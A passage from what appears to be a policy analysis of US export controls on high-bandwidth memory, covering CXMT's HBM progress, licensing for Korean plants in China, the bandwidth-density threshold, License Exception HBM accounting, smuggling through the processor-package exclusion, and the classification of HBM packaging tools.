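CXMT nevertheless moved on to HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described an early production run, made before the process is fully ready, and named Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head among the companies testing the memory. They could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests go well. Of the sources who told Reuters about yields of 20% to 30%, one said the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and one expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

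Nearly all of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project. The yield figures may not be comparable, since some could include bad dies while others count only failed stacks. But the accounts agree that CXMT can make HBM samples and that most of the HBM it makes doesn't work.

The main obstacle no longer seems to be the DRAM cell. CXMT has dies that are good enough for HBM3 but struggles with vias and stacking, so denying it more advanced DRAM tools would do little to keep its yields low. Controls on those tools could still limit how many wafers it can waste. If CXMT set aside 10,000 wafers a month for HBM and got 12 stacks from each, as in the example above, it would make 120,000 stacks a month, enough for 15,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. It could raise that number by improving its yield or using more wafers. CXMT made a profit of about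 $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so it can pay for many defective stacks.

### Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China

The definition of an advanced chip applies regardless of who owns the plant, so it also created a problem for two South Korean companies with plants in China. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. Only the Wuxi plant could in principle make dies for HBM, because HBM contains no NAND. But NAND with 128 or more layers also counts as advanced under the EAR, so the other two plants needed relief from the rules too.

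In October 2022, the US government gave both companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023, it replaced the exemption with Validated End-User (VEU) status, which lets a named foreign site receive specified controlled items without individual licences. VEU status had no fixed end date, which matters because factories plan their equipment years ahead.

BIS revoked the status in August 2025, effective at the end of that year. It said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing plants but did not intend to let them expand capacity or upgrade their technology. The companies then received annual licences to bring equipment to their Chinese plants in 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. They avoided a sudden stop but now need new approval from Washington each year.

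The terms for 2027 do not seem to have been public at the start of December 2026. In August, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies planned to spend more on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and to upgrade existing lines there. Expansion looked harder, since *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported in November that, according to people familiar with the matter, US officials were holding up approval for American tools at Dalian. SK hynix had argued that more production in Dalian would help it pay for new memory plants in New York, a potential investment that *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) put at $45 billion.

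That dispute is about NAND, so it has little direct effect on HBM. SK hynix's plant in Wuxi matters more. The company makes its HBM in South Korea, but Wuxi supplies much of its ordinary DRAM. If the plant fell behind for lack of new tools, SK hynix might have to use some of its South Korean wafers for ordinary DRAM, leaving fewer for the HBM it sells to American chip designers.

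## How is high-bandwidth memory itself controlled?

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ECCN 3A090.c to the US control list to slow China's efforts to build its own AI chips. The entry restricts sales of HBM by SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to Chinese chip designers, who have good reason to buy from them while CXMT struggles to stack working HBM. Exporters had to comply from 31 December, four weeks after the rule took effect, so Chinese buyers had a little time to add to their stocks.

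The entry's only threshold is a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, whatever the memory's capacity or number of layers.

### The bandwidth-density threshold

The exporter calculates the density by dividing the stack's bandwidth by the area it covers. An HBM3E stack that delivers 1,024 GB/s and covers about 110 square millimetres has a density of 1,024 ÷ 110, or about 9.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The table repeats the calculation for older generations and for GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. The speeds are common for each type and the areas are approximate, so the last column shows how small each device would have to be for the control to apply.

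| Memory | Data connections | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Controlled if smaller than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | 32 at 16 Gb/s | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | 32 mm² |
| HBM2 | 1,024 at 2 Gb/s | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 mm² |
| HBM2E | 1,024 at 3.2 Gb/s | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | 205 mm² |
| HBM3 | 1,024 at 6.4 Gb/s | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | 410 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,024 at 8 Gb/s | 1,024 | 110 | 9.3 | 512 mm² |

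Even HBM2 is well above the threshold, and BIS stated that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded it. Ordinary memory is far below it. A DDR5 chip that delivers 3.2 GB/s would need a licence only if it fit into 1.6 square millimetres. BIS could therefore restrict HBM without restricting the memory in phones, PCs and games consoles. It also won't have to rewrite the entry to cover HBM4, which roughly doubles the bandwidth of each stack.

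A simple limit on bandwidth would have been easier to evade. If BIS had set the limit at 500 GB/s per stack, a memory maker could have halved the HBM3 design to produce stacks with 410 GB/s and an area of 55 square millimetres. Two of these would give a processor the same bandwidth in the same space as one full-size stack, and neither would need a licence. Their bandwidth density would still be 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS said it used density because chip designers could otherwise switch to a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost.

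The formula's treatment of area is less robust. When a package contains the stack, BIS uses the area of the package, so the same memory has a lower density in a larger package. This makes little difference for the stacks chipmakers normally buy, which come ready to mount on an interposer, but a definition that used only the stack's area would be harder to evade.

In a technical note to the entry, BIS also counts any DRAM above the density threshold as HBM, whether or not it conforms to the HBM standard published by JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the controls just by changing the number of connections or leaving out a feature the standard requires. The note also keeps HBM under control when the attached logic chip serves only as a control interface for the memory, so a manufacturer cannot claim that such a base die makes the stack an uncontrolled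 combination of memory and logic.

### Destinations and licence policy

HBM needs a licence for export to Macau and to the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China. This list is shorter than the one for AI processors. When BIS wrote the HBM rule, processors also needed a licence for many other countries, in groups D:1 and D:4, but loose HBM could go to those countries without one. A local company in Vietnam can usually buy HBM without a licence, although a separate end-use control covers Chinese-owned companies there.

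The licence policy also depends on who owns the buyer. BIS presumes denial for Chinese companies, but approval for a plant in China owned by a company from outside the D:5 countries and Macau, such as a South Korean or American firm.

HBM sold on its own is controlled more strictly than some products that contain it. Two licence exceptions let exporters ship certain AI chips without an individual licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed both to HBM because it feared that buyers would fit the stacks to other chips. The contrast grew in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China, roughly those in the class of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. A Chinese company might now get permission to buy an H200 with six stacks of HBM3E attached, but its application for the stacks alone would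 almost certainly fail. The difference makes some sense because separate stacks would help Huawei to replace Nvidia, whereas buying the finished chip keeps the company dependent on Nvidia.

In November 2026, BIS published a broad reading of the end-use control on companies with Chinese parents. The law firm Holland & Knight's analysis, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), quotes BIS's view that the words "for an entity" have always included exports on a Chinese company's behalf, such as when that company is the indirect purchaser. BIS told companies that had read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. The December 2024 rule uses the same phrase for HBM. If BIS reads it the same way there, a seller that knows a Chinese chip designer is paying for HBM stacks needs a licence to deliver them to a packaging company in Taiwan.

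Software and technology for developing or producing HBM above the threshold also need a licence for the same destinations, so a company cannot avoid the rule by sending designs to China instead of the stacks themselves.

### Why do stacks made in South Korea need a US licence?

Most HBM comes from South Korea and never enters the United States. BIS regulates it through the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which is separate from the rules for chipmaking machines. Foreign direct product rules can cover a product with no American parts, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out.

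For a stack from SK hynix, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The stack is above the density threshold, so it belongs to entry 3A090.c.
2. The company used specified American technology or software to make it, or made it in a plant where an important machine is itself a product of such technology. Since SK hynix's process relies on the kinds of etching and deposition tools that Applied Materials and Lam Research sell, this condition is easy to meet.
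3. US export rules therefore apply to the stack, and whether it needs a licence depends on where it is going and for whom.

The third step matters when a buyer passes the stacks on. SK hynix can ship HBM to a customer in Taiwan without a US licence, unless it knows that the order is for a Chinese company. But the stacks remain under US jurisdiction, and anyone who sends them on to China needs a licence. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule even as it abolished most of the framework that had introduced that scope.

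The day after the US announcement, South Korea's trade ministry said that most of the world's chipmakers used American technology and so came under the rule, according to KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu*. The ministry expected some effect on the country's HBM producers but thought they could limit the damage by switching to forms of export that complied with US rules. It also promised to raise with Washington the difficulties they faced.

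### License Exception HBM

A licence exception lets exporters who meet certain conditions ship goods without the licence they would otherwise need. BIS created one for HBM because American and allied companies also use packaging plants in China, and it wanted them to be able to send memory there for assembly without losing track of it.

The exception applies only to memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. On the figures in the table, HBM2 qualifies, but every later generation is too dense. A faster version of HBM2, with 2.4 gigabits per second on each connection, is almost exactly at the limit. The exception therefore doesn't help anyone who wants memory for a modern AI accelerator.

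A South Korean manufacturer might want to send 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a packaging plant in China. It is eligible because its headquarters are in an allied country and it has no Chinese parent. The company that designed the final chip must buy the stacks directly from the manufacturer, not through a distributor, so that the manufacturer knows who will end up with them.

The stacks must then go directly to the packaging plant, passing only through freight forwarders and customs agents that the plant has hired. If the plant is in China, it can't also produce advanced-node chips, which keeps the memory away from the companies best able to use it for something else.

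The next step depends on who owns the plant. If the owner is from the United States or an allied country, the plant confirms in writing that it has packaged the stacks and sent the finished chips to the named designer. If the owner is a Chinese company, the plant must first return the finished chips to the manufacturer, which counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it sent. The manufacturer keeps a record of the count, which BIS can ask to see, and then forwards the chips to the designer. In both cases, the finished chip must normally be below the thresholds for controlled AI chips.

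Suppose an HBM manufacturer ships 10,000 stacks and each chip contains two, so it expects 5,000 chips back. If 4,960 arrive, 80 stacks are missing, or 0.8%. If only 4,930 arrive, 140 are missing, or 1.4%. A discrepancy above 1% is a "red flag", which the manufacturer must explain before forwarding the chips or sending any more HBM to that designer or packaging plant.

If the manufacturer cannot explain the difference, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of discovering it. The report gives the date of shipment, the numbers sent and returned, the designer, the plant's name and address, the end use, and what the manufacturer has done or plans to do about the problem.

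### A small system of material accounting

This procedure resembles the accounting that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium, which compares how much material enters a site with how much leaves and prompts an investigation when the difference is too large to dismiss. The approach suits HBM well because stacks are separate objects, so nobody has to estimate a quantity from samples, and because a stack inside a finished package is hard to remove without damage. As a penalty, the rule also stops the trade until the exporter explains the loss, with no decision needed from BIS.

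This system is much weaker than the nuclear one, however. The exporter, which has a commercial interest in keeping its customer, does the counting, and no outside inspector visits the plant. The 1% tolerance also seems to apply to each comparison separately, so a plant that kept back 0.9% of every shipment would never trigger a report, even if the missing stacks eventually numbered in the thousands. A limit on the running total would fix this.

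BIS's explanation does not mention scrap, so the treatment of defective products is also unclear. Packaging always ruins some chips, and losses could easily exceed 1%. The explanation refers to stacks inside the packages that come back, so a plant would presumably have to return defective chips as well as good ones. If it threw the defective chips away, their missing stacks would look the same as stolen ones.

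There is little public evidence of how often companies use the exception. When BIS estimated the rule's paperwork burden, it expected about ten discrepancy reports a year, which suggests that it expected either few users or few problems. US export filings have a licence code for the exception, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a December 2024 notice to exporters, so the government can identify shipments that leave the United States under it. But a Korean manufacturer shipping from Korea to China would not normally make a US export filing, so the code probably misses much of the relevant trade.

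The exception is probably little used, because it covers an old generation of memory and many of the same companies could use a temporary general licence instead until the end of 2026.

### The exclusion for memory packaged with a processor

Entry 3A090.c applies to HBM as a separate product. A technical note excludes packages that contain both HBM and logic if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Nvidia's accelerators, for instance, fall under 3A090.a and 3A090.b, the entries for AI chips.

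BIS added the exclusion because, without it, a single accelerator could fall under two entries with different destinations and licence policies. BIS also considered the existing processor controls sufficient, since a chip powerful enough to cause concern would need a licence anyway.

The main measure in the controls on processors is total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, far above the main threshold of 4,800. A second measure divides TPP by the area of the chip. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so a package with a weak processor can stay below both thresholds however much HBM it contains.

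Large amounts of memory could already reach China legally through this gap in Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's peak processing speed but more memory bandwidth, which makes it good at generating text. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth. So the government can restrict a package because of its memory, and in this case it did so by writing to Nvidia instead of changing the entry.

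Customers buy the H20 for its computing, but in early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers were using the exclusion to ship packages whose processors served only to disguise the memory. The packages contained HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, and the buyers in China wanted only the HBM.

These shipments were probably illegal under the existing text. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. If processing is not dominant, the exclusion does not apply and the HBM needs a licence. But BIS did not explain how to decide which function is dominant, and the exporter makes the first judgement. A limit on the whole package's memory bandwidth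 would give customs officers a number to check, which they now lack, when a package is declared as a low-end processor.

Oddly, the rules can therefore require closer tracking of slow memory than of fast memory. A manufacturer that sends slow HBM2 to a Chinese-owned packaging plant must count every stack that comes back. But if a plant outside China attaches much faster HBM3E to a weak processor, the package can leave as an ordinary chip without anyone having to count the stacks.

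Reported prices suggest strong demand. A broker in Shenzhen said that a stack of HBM3E had risen from a few hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of The Information's report. At that price, the six to eight stacks in an accelerator would cost $24,000 to $32,000. Many of the buyers were Huawei customers. Huawei had reportedly told some of them to find their own memory for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT.

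Prices like these would be hard to explain if China had plenty of HBM, so the controls are probably having an effect. The prices alone are not enough to estimate how many stacks get through, and a worldwide shortage of HBM would have raised them even without controls. The account also depends mainly on anonymous brokers and smugglers, who may exaggerate. But TechRadar notes that SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Dylan Patel works, described a similar arrangement in April 2025.

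There is no evidence that Samsung or SK hynix sold the memory to Huawei directly. SK hynix says it follows US and South Korean export rules and has not supplied Huawei since the 2020 US restrictions. The manufacturers are still at some risk. TSMC faced a US investigation after its chips turned up in Huawei products in 2024, according to SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자* (2026), a South Korean news report.

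Neither government seems to have responded publicly to the report by the start of December 2026. South Korean customs had already found about $560 million of trade violations by May that year, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips that companies had exported without permission or under false declarations, but the figure does not separate HBM from other goods. One smuggler told The Information that he expected stricter enforcement in both countries and planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

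### The entry at the end of 2026

BIS has amended the wider entry 3A090 several times since December 2024, mostly to change the rules for processors. The density threshold and the exclusion for packages were still in force when TechRadar described them in early November 2026.

The latest change came on 19 November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This rule restricts the supply of AI chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it tightens the approvals for chip designers and packaging companies. It affects HBM less than processors. The new data-centre control covers items in entry 3A090 except those in 3A090.c, the HBM category, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exception makes sense because memory stacks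 can't provide computing power on their own.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will send them on to China. Loose HBM is probably exempt from this requirement too, because BIS placed the requirement in a paragraph of its regulations from which it had excluded HBM in 2024. Unless BIS also removed that exclusion, a seller can still ship HBM3E to Malaysia without a licence, as long as it does not know that a Chinese company is behind the order. If BIS is right about the risk of diversion in these countries, that risk would seem to apply to memory as well.

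The temporary general licence was due to expire on 31 December 2026. It lets eligible companies send HBM to China for manufacturing without applying to BIS, mainly when the finished products will be used elsewhere. HBM has an additional allowance because some consumer electronics contain it. Once the memory is inside a product that is not itself a controlled AI chip or computer, that product may go to any destination, subject to the other export rules. (BIS described this as a one-year period of adjustment, although the date it set was two years away.)

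BIS does not seem to have extended the temporary licence by the start of December. National Law Review and A&O Shearman both list exceptions and authorisations that the November rule kept or abolished, and neither mentions this one. If the licence lapses, companies from outside China could still use License Exception HBM for memory below its ceiling, or apply for individual licences under the presumption of approval. They would face more paperwork and delay, but probably few refusals. The exception would also become narrower, because it allows packaging plants with American or allied owners to put HBM into controlled AI chips only when the temporary licence permits it.

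In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the United States to relax its HBM controls as part of a trade deal. This supports the view that the controls were hurting China, although governments also make demands they expect to drop. More than a year later, the HBM entry, 3A090.c, was still on the control list.

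## Which packaging tools need a US licence for China?

Of the machines that package HBM, only two kinds of etcher need a US licence for every buyer in China. One cuts through-silicon vias, and the other exposes them from the back of the wafer. Some software for designing multi-die packages also needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added all three to the control list in December 2024, in the same rule that restricted HBM. An ordinary Chinese company can generally buy bonders, grinders, dicing saws, moulding presses and memory testers without a US licence.

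The table shows the closest entry on the US list for each tool. "Probably" and "possibly" mark cases where the entry's wording can be read in more than one way.

| Step | Tool | Closest entry | Licence for every buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the vias | Fast, precise etcher for deep vias | 3B001.c.4 | Yes |
| Cutting the vias | Slower or less precise etcher | 3B991.b.1.h, or 3B993.c.3 for some | No |
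| Lining the vias | Vapour deposition and sputtering tools | 3B991.b.1.i and b.1.f | No |
| Filling the vias | Copper plating tool | None | No |
| Attaching and removing the carrier | Temporary bonder and debonder | None, or possibly 3B991.b.1.k | No |
| Thinning | Grinder | Possibly 3B991.b.1.k | No |
| Exposing the vias | Dry etcher with endpoint detection and thickness compensation | 3B001.c.3 | Yes |
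| Cutting out the dies | Saw or laser | None, or possibly 3B991.b.1.k | No |
| Stacking with solder bumps | Thermocompression bonder | Probably 3B991.b.3 | No |
| Stacking without bumps | Hybrid bonder | Possibly 3B991.b.3 | No |
| Encasing the stack | Moulding press | None | No |
| Printing interposer wiring | Lithography stepper | 3B991.b.2.f | No |
| Inspection | Optical inspection tool | 3B992.b.1 for finer tools | No |
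| Testing dies on the wafer | Wafer prober | 3B992.b.3 | No |
| Testing stacks | Memory tester | Usually none | No |
| Designing the package | Software for combining several dies | 3D992.b | Yes |

### What "uncontrolled" means

Calling a bonder "uncontrolled" usually means only that an ordinary Chinese buyer can get one without a licence. It may still need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or the seller knows of a restricted use.

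How strictly a tool is controlled depends on its entry number. The 3B001 tools in the table need a licence for anywhere in China. Whether a 3B993 tool needs one depends on the buyer or its plant. BIS controls 3B991 and 3B992 only for anti-terrorism reasons, and items in these two entries generally need no licence for China.

A machine that is under US jurisdiction but fits no entry is classified as EAR99. An American moulding press would probably be in this category. A Japanese press with little American content would normally be outside US jurisdiction, so BIS would need to write a new rule to stop its sale, even to a buyer on the Entity List.

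### The via etcher

A via etcher falls under 3B001.c.4 if it etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres per minute, achieves an aspect ratio of at least 10:1, and keeps depth variation across the wafer to 2% or less.

BIS believed that an aspect ratio of 10:1 would separate the vias in advanced packaging from those in legacy processes. A hole 50 micrometres wide and 100 deep has a ratio of 2:1. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep has a ratio of 10:1 and is much harder to make, because the etching gases must reach the bottom and the waste must escape while the walls stay straight.

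The limit on variation matters because the manufacturer later thins the wafer from the back until the vias appear. Two per cent of 50 micrometres is 1 micrometre. If the depths varied much more than that, the deepest vias would stick out while the shallowest were still buried, and a single buried via can mean a dead connection. (BIS did not specify how to calculate the variation, and toolmakers have several ways of doing it.)

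The etch rate mostly affects cost. At 7 micrometres per minute, a via 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes to etch, and the machine etches all the vias on a wafer at once. BIS considered speed and uniformity important for high-volume production, but a slower machine can make equally good vias.

Suppose that each month a factory processes 10,000 wafers and runs each etching chamber for 600 hours. Ignoring loading time, it would need two chambers that etch 7 micrometres per minute, or four that etch at half that speed. A company that could not buy the controlled machine could therefore do the same work with four of the slower chambers, which need no country-wide licence.

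The 10:1 threshold may also be a little high for the tallest stacks. The industry standard currently limits HBM packages to a height of about 775 micrometres, according to ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026), a report on the toolmaker Hanmi. A stack with sixteen DRAM dies and a base die has seventeen layers, so each layer can average at most 46 micrometres, including the gap. A via 5 micrometres wide in such a die would have a finished aspect ratio of about 9:1.

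This is a problem only if the threshold describes the vias the customer wants. If it describes the most the machine can do, which seems the more natural reading, an etcher that cuts vias at 9:1 can often also cut them at 10:1. Manufacturers also cut the vias slightly deeper than the finished die is thick.

BIS reviews licence applications for these etchers case by case if the buyer is not making advanced-node chips and no other control on users or uses applies. This is less strict than the policy for most tools in 3B001, so a Chinese packaging company without a chip factory might get a licence.

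### The reveal etcher

Entry 3B001.c.3 covers the machine that exposes through-silicon vias after grinding. BIS described it as equipment for packaging chips with these vias and gave HBM as its example. BIS had listed no such machine in 2023.

Grinding down to the tips of the vias would smear copper across the silicon, which damages circuits. The manufacturer therefore leaves a few micrometres of silicon above them and removes the rest with a "reveal" etch, which attacks silicon much faster than the insulator around the copper.

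The grinder never leaves a perfectly even layer. An etcher under 3B001.c.3 can compensate for this, for instance by etching faster where the wafer is thicker. It also has endpoint detection, a sensor that detects when the vias have appeared so that the machine can stop. Without these features, the manufacturer would have to use a fixed etching time, which would leave some vias buried and others too exposed. BIS associated both features with high yields in mass production.

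The machine must also have at least two independent radio-frequency power sources and two independent gas sources. These let the operator adjust the etching plasma in more than one way, such as by changing the gas flow at the edge of the wafer but not at the centre.

The entry is fairly narrow because a tool must have all four features, and it covers only dry etching, which uses a plasma. Manufacturers can instead remove the silicon with liquid chemicals, known as wet etching. 3B001 lists wet etching tools only if they remove silicon-germanium at least a hundred times faster than silicon, which is useful for making advanced transistors but irrelevant to vias.

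Foreign-made versions of both etchers can also need a US licence, because BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to this part of the list. The usual exemption for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands applies. Chinese supply weakens the control more than this exemption does, because AMEC and Naura already sell via etchers suitable for packaging HBM.

### Package design software

Entry 3D992.b covers software for combining several dies in one package. It applies only to programs that do floor planning, which means deciding where each die goes, and that design or simulate the dies and the package together.

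Designing a processor and an HBM stack together matters because dense connections interfere with one another. Each part may work alone, but their signals can degrade on the interposer. Software that models the whole package can detect this before an expensive prototype is made.

In its explanation, BIS described software with "complex 3D floorplans" and advanced simulations of signal loss and electromagnetic interference. The entry itself is broader, because it does not require a complex or three-dimensional floor plan, and either joint design or joint simulation is enough. Exporters have to follow the entry rather than the explanation, so the control may cover some fairly ordinary design software.

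BIS also clarified that a licence key counts as the software it unlocks. A Chinese company that bought a program before December 2024 may therefore be unable to renew it unless its supplier gets an export licence. This gives BIS some influence over existing software users, whereas it can influence companies that already own an etcher only through spare parts and servicing.

The software entry affects accelerator designers such as Huawei more than CXMT. It could make it harder for them to place memory beside a processor, while an HBM maker like CXMT needs less help with floor planning because it stacks identical dies to a published standard.

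### Tools with a weak listing or none

3B001 lists many deposition tools, but most are for metals such as cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium, or for features more than a hundred times narrower than a via. Tools that line vias with insulator or sputter a thin metal layer onto them generally fall under 3B991. Copper plating tools do not seem to fit any entry, because the plating paragraph in 3B001 covers only cobalt. Applied Materials and Lam Research are major suppliers of this equipment, so BIS could restrict much of it without help from other governments.

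Grinding equipment is harder to classify. Entry 3B991 includes equipment for "backside processing of wafers thinner than 100 micrometer and the subsequent separation thereof". HBM wafers are thinner than that, but an exporter could argue that "and" limits the paragraph to machines that both thin a wafer and separate it into dies, and most grinders don't do both. A note also excludes some equipment that polishes one side of a wafer.

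The same phrase might include a dicing machine designed for very thin wafers, and even a debonder if "separation" can mean lifting a wafer off its carrier. These are all strained readings, and an ordinary saw is probably EAR99. A plasma dicer, however, is a kind of etcher, so it could fall under the etching paragraph of 3B991.

The entry does not describe moulding presses, which encase HBM in resin. The closest item is a machine for a different process, sealing heated caps onto ceramic packages.

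Steppers for interposers are in 3B991 if they can print features smaller than 2.5 micrometres or use light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres. They fall far short of the country-wide threshold in 3B001, a resolution of 45 nanometres or less. BIS calculates resolution by multiplying the wavelength by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can use. By this formula, a stepper with 365-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 0.5 has a resolution of about 183 nanometres, which is more than fine enough for interposer wiring that is often around a micrometre wide.

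One paragraph in 3B993 covers inspection tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, but packaging defects such as cracked bumps and misaligned dies are usually measured in micrometres. 3B992 covers optical tools that detect defects of 0.6 micrometres or less on a wafer. A tool that detects only larger packaging defects may not be listed at all.

Entry 3B992 covers many fast testers for integrated circuits but excludes those specially designed for memories, so a tester for an ordinary processor can have a stricter classification than one for HBM. Neither needs a country-wide licence for China, so the difference doesn't matter for most sales. The entry also covers probers, which touch the contacts on a wafer so that a tester can check the dies, if they can handle devices with more than 68 terminals. This includes probers for HBM, which has far more terminals than that.

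### Does 3B991 cover bonders?

The low-level entry describes assembly equipment, and two of its paragraphs could apply to bonders. Much of the wording is old. The examples include beam lead and tape bonders, and a note elsewhere in the entry exempts equipment on sale before 1980.

One paragraph covers programmable die bonders that place dies to within 10 micrometres, have a stage that moves more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction, and are specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits". A bonder for HBM easily meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain. In US export rules, a hybrid integrated circuit is roughly a set of dies or other components joined into a unit that people do not normally take apart. An HBM stack might qualify, as might an accelerator. (The term has no connection with hybrid bonding.)

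The other paragraph covers programmable "equipment for producing multiple bonds in a single operation". This seems to describe a thermocompression bonder, which presses a die down and joins thousands of bumps at once. It describes a hybrid bonder less well, because the insulating surfaces stick together when the tool places the die, but the copper pads join later in an oven.

A thermocompression bonder is probably in 3B991, and a hybrid bonder may be. Selling either one to an ordinary Chinese company normally requires no licence, whether it is classified as 3B991 or EAR99.

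Classification can matter a great deal for a foreign-made bonder going to a "footnote 5" company on the Entity List, because the foreign direct product rule for those companies covers most equipment in 3B991 but nothing classified as EAR99. A modern bonder contains chips, so BIS presumes that it meets the rule's test for American technology. For this purpose, BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of a chip's production, although it excludes most packaging from "production" in its end-use control.

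The December 2024 text produces different results for different sellers. Suppose three companies want to sell a bonder in 3B991 to XMC, the footnote 5 memory company in Wuhan:

- ASMPT, shipping from Singapore, would need a US licence.
- Hanmi, shipping from South Korea, would not. South Korea lacks the full exemption, but its exporters need a licence under this rule only for tools in 3B993.
- Besi, shipping from the Netherlands, would not, because its government has the full exemption and Besi has no Chinese parent.

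Hanmi would need a licence if it instead kept the bonder in stock at a Chinese subsidiary and later sold it to XMC from there, because the rule treats that sale as a transfer within China. Two identical bonders could therefore have different licence requirements depending on whether they left South Korea with a buyer already named.

BIS could remove much of this uncertainty by naming thermocompression and hybrid bonders in 3B993. The footnote 5 rule would then clearly cover both, and Hanmi would need a US licence to sell to XMC unless South Korea had an equivalent control. BIS could do this without imposing a country-wide licence requirement.

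### Changes since December 2024

The December 2024 rule added no bonders or grinders to 3B001, 3B993 or 3B994. 3B994, a new entry, lists only ion implanters and some measuring equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not seem to have changed this by December 2026. It amended the control list again in January 2025, but that rule mainly covered checks on customers for advanced chips and the definition of advanced DRAM. In November 2025, Zakaria still found no restrictions on the equipment used to bond HBM.

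The list has changed slightly since then. The 3B994 heading in *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy from July 2026, includes specially designed components and accessories, which the 2024 heading did not mention. A June copy of 3B991, also titled *Classification Details*, indicates that the low-level entry still existed.

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security also amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, but its summary mentions data centres, advanced chips and the companies that make or package them, not packaging machines. Holland & Knight describe the rule as an expansion of controls on advanced chips, computers and related software and technology. The rule does not seem to make bonders harder for packaging companies to buy.

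### Are bonders the most important gap?

One argument for listing bonders is that better bonding could quickly increase CXMT's HBM output, since its low yields reportedly come partly from trouble aligning and joining the dies.

If bonding caused all the losses, a 27% yield on eight-layer stacks would mean that about 85% of bonds succeeded. Raising that to 96% would increase the yield to around 70%, similar to the yield Reuters reported for SK hynix. CXMT could then sell more than twice as many stacks from the same number of wafers. Some of the losses come from other steps, so the real benefit would be smaller.

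Bonders also look practical to control. Few companies make the best ones, and none of the leaders is Chinese. The market is small, so a restriction would cost the industry much less than one on etchers or lithography machines. The suppliers also have to visit the machines to keep them running, as SK hynix learned when Hanmi withdrew its engineers.

China is trying to make its own packaging tools. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that the country's largest toolmakers are buying their way into the technology. Analysts told Hsiao that connecting chips more densely is one of the few ways left for Chinese companies to narrow the performance gap, because US controls limit their access to the tools for making the smallest transistors. Huawei has made this approach, which it calls the "Tau scaling law", part of its strategy.

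Much of this Chinese equipment is not yet ready for mass production. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a digest of a South Korean news story, reports that Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing (which it calls HuaHai Qingke) are applying their experience in etching, deposition and polishing to packaging, but that many of the new tools are in early validation. If that is right, restricting foreign bonders would still hurt Chinese factories, though perhaps only for a few years. It would also give the factories a stronger reason to accept imperfect domestic machines and help improve them.

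Foreign suppliers are openly looking for customers in China. Hanmi showed two new bonders at a trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026. The machines place processors and HBM side by side on an interposer, so they are for assembling accelerators, not memory stacks. ZDNet Korea reported that chip foundries in China and Taiwan had asked for the equipment and that Hanmi was about to supply it. China therefore seems able to buy new machines for both main bonding steps in an AI chip.

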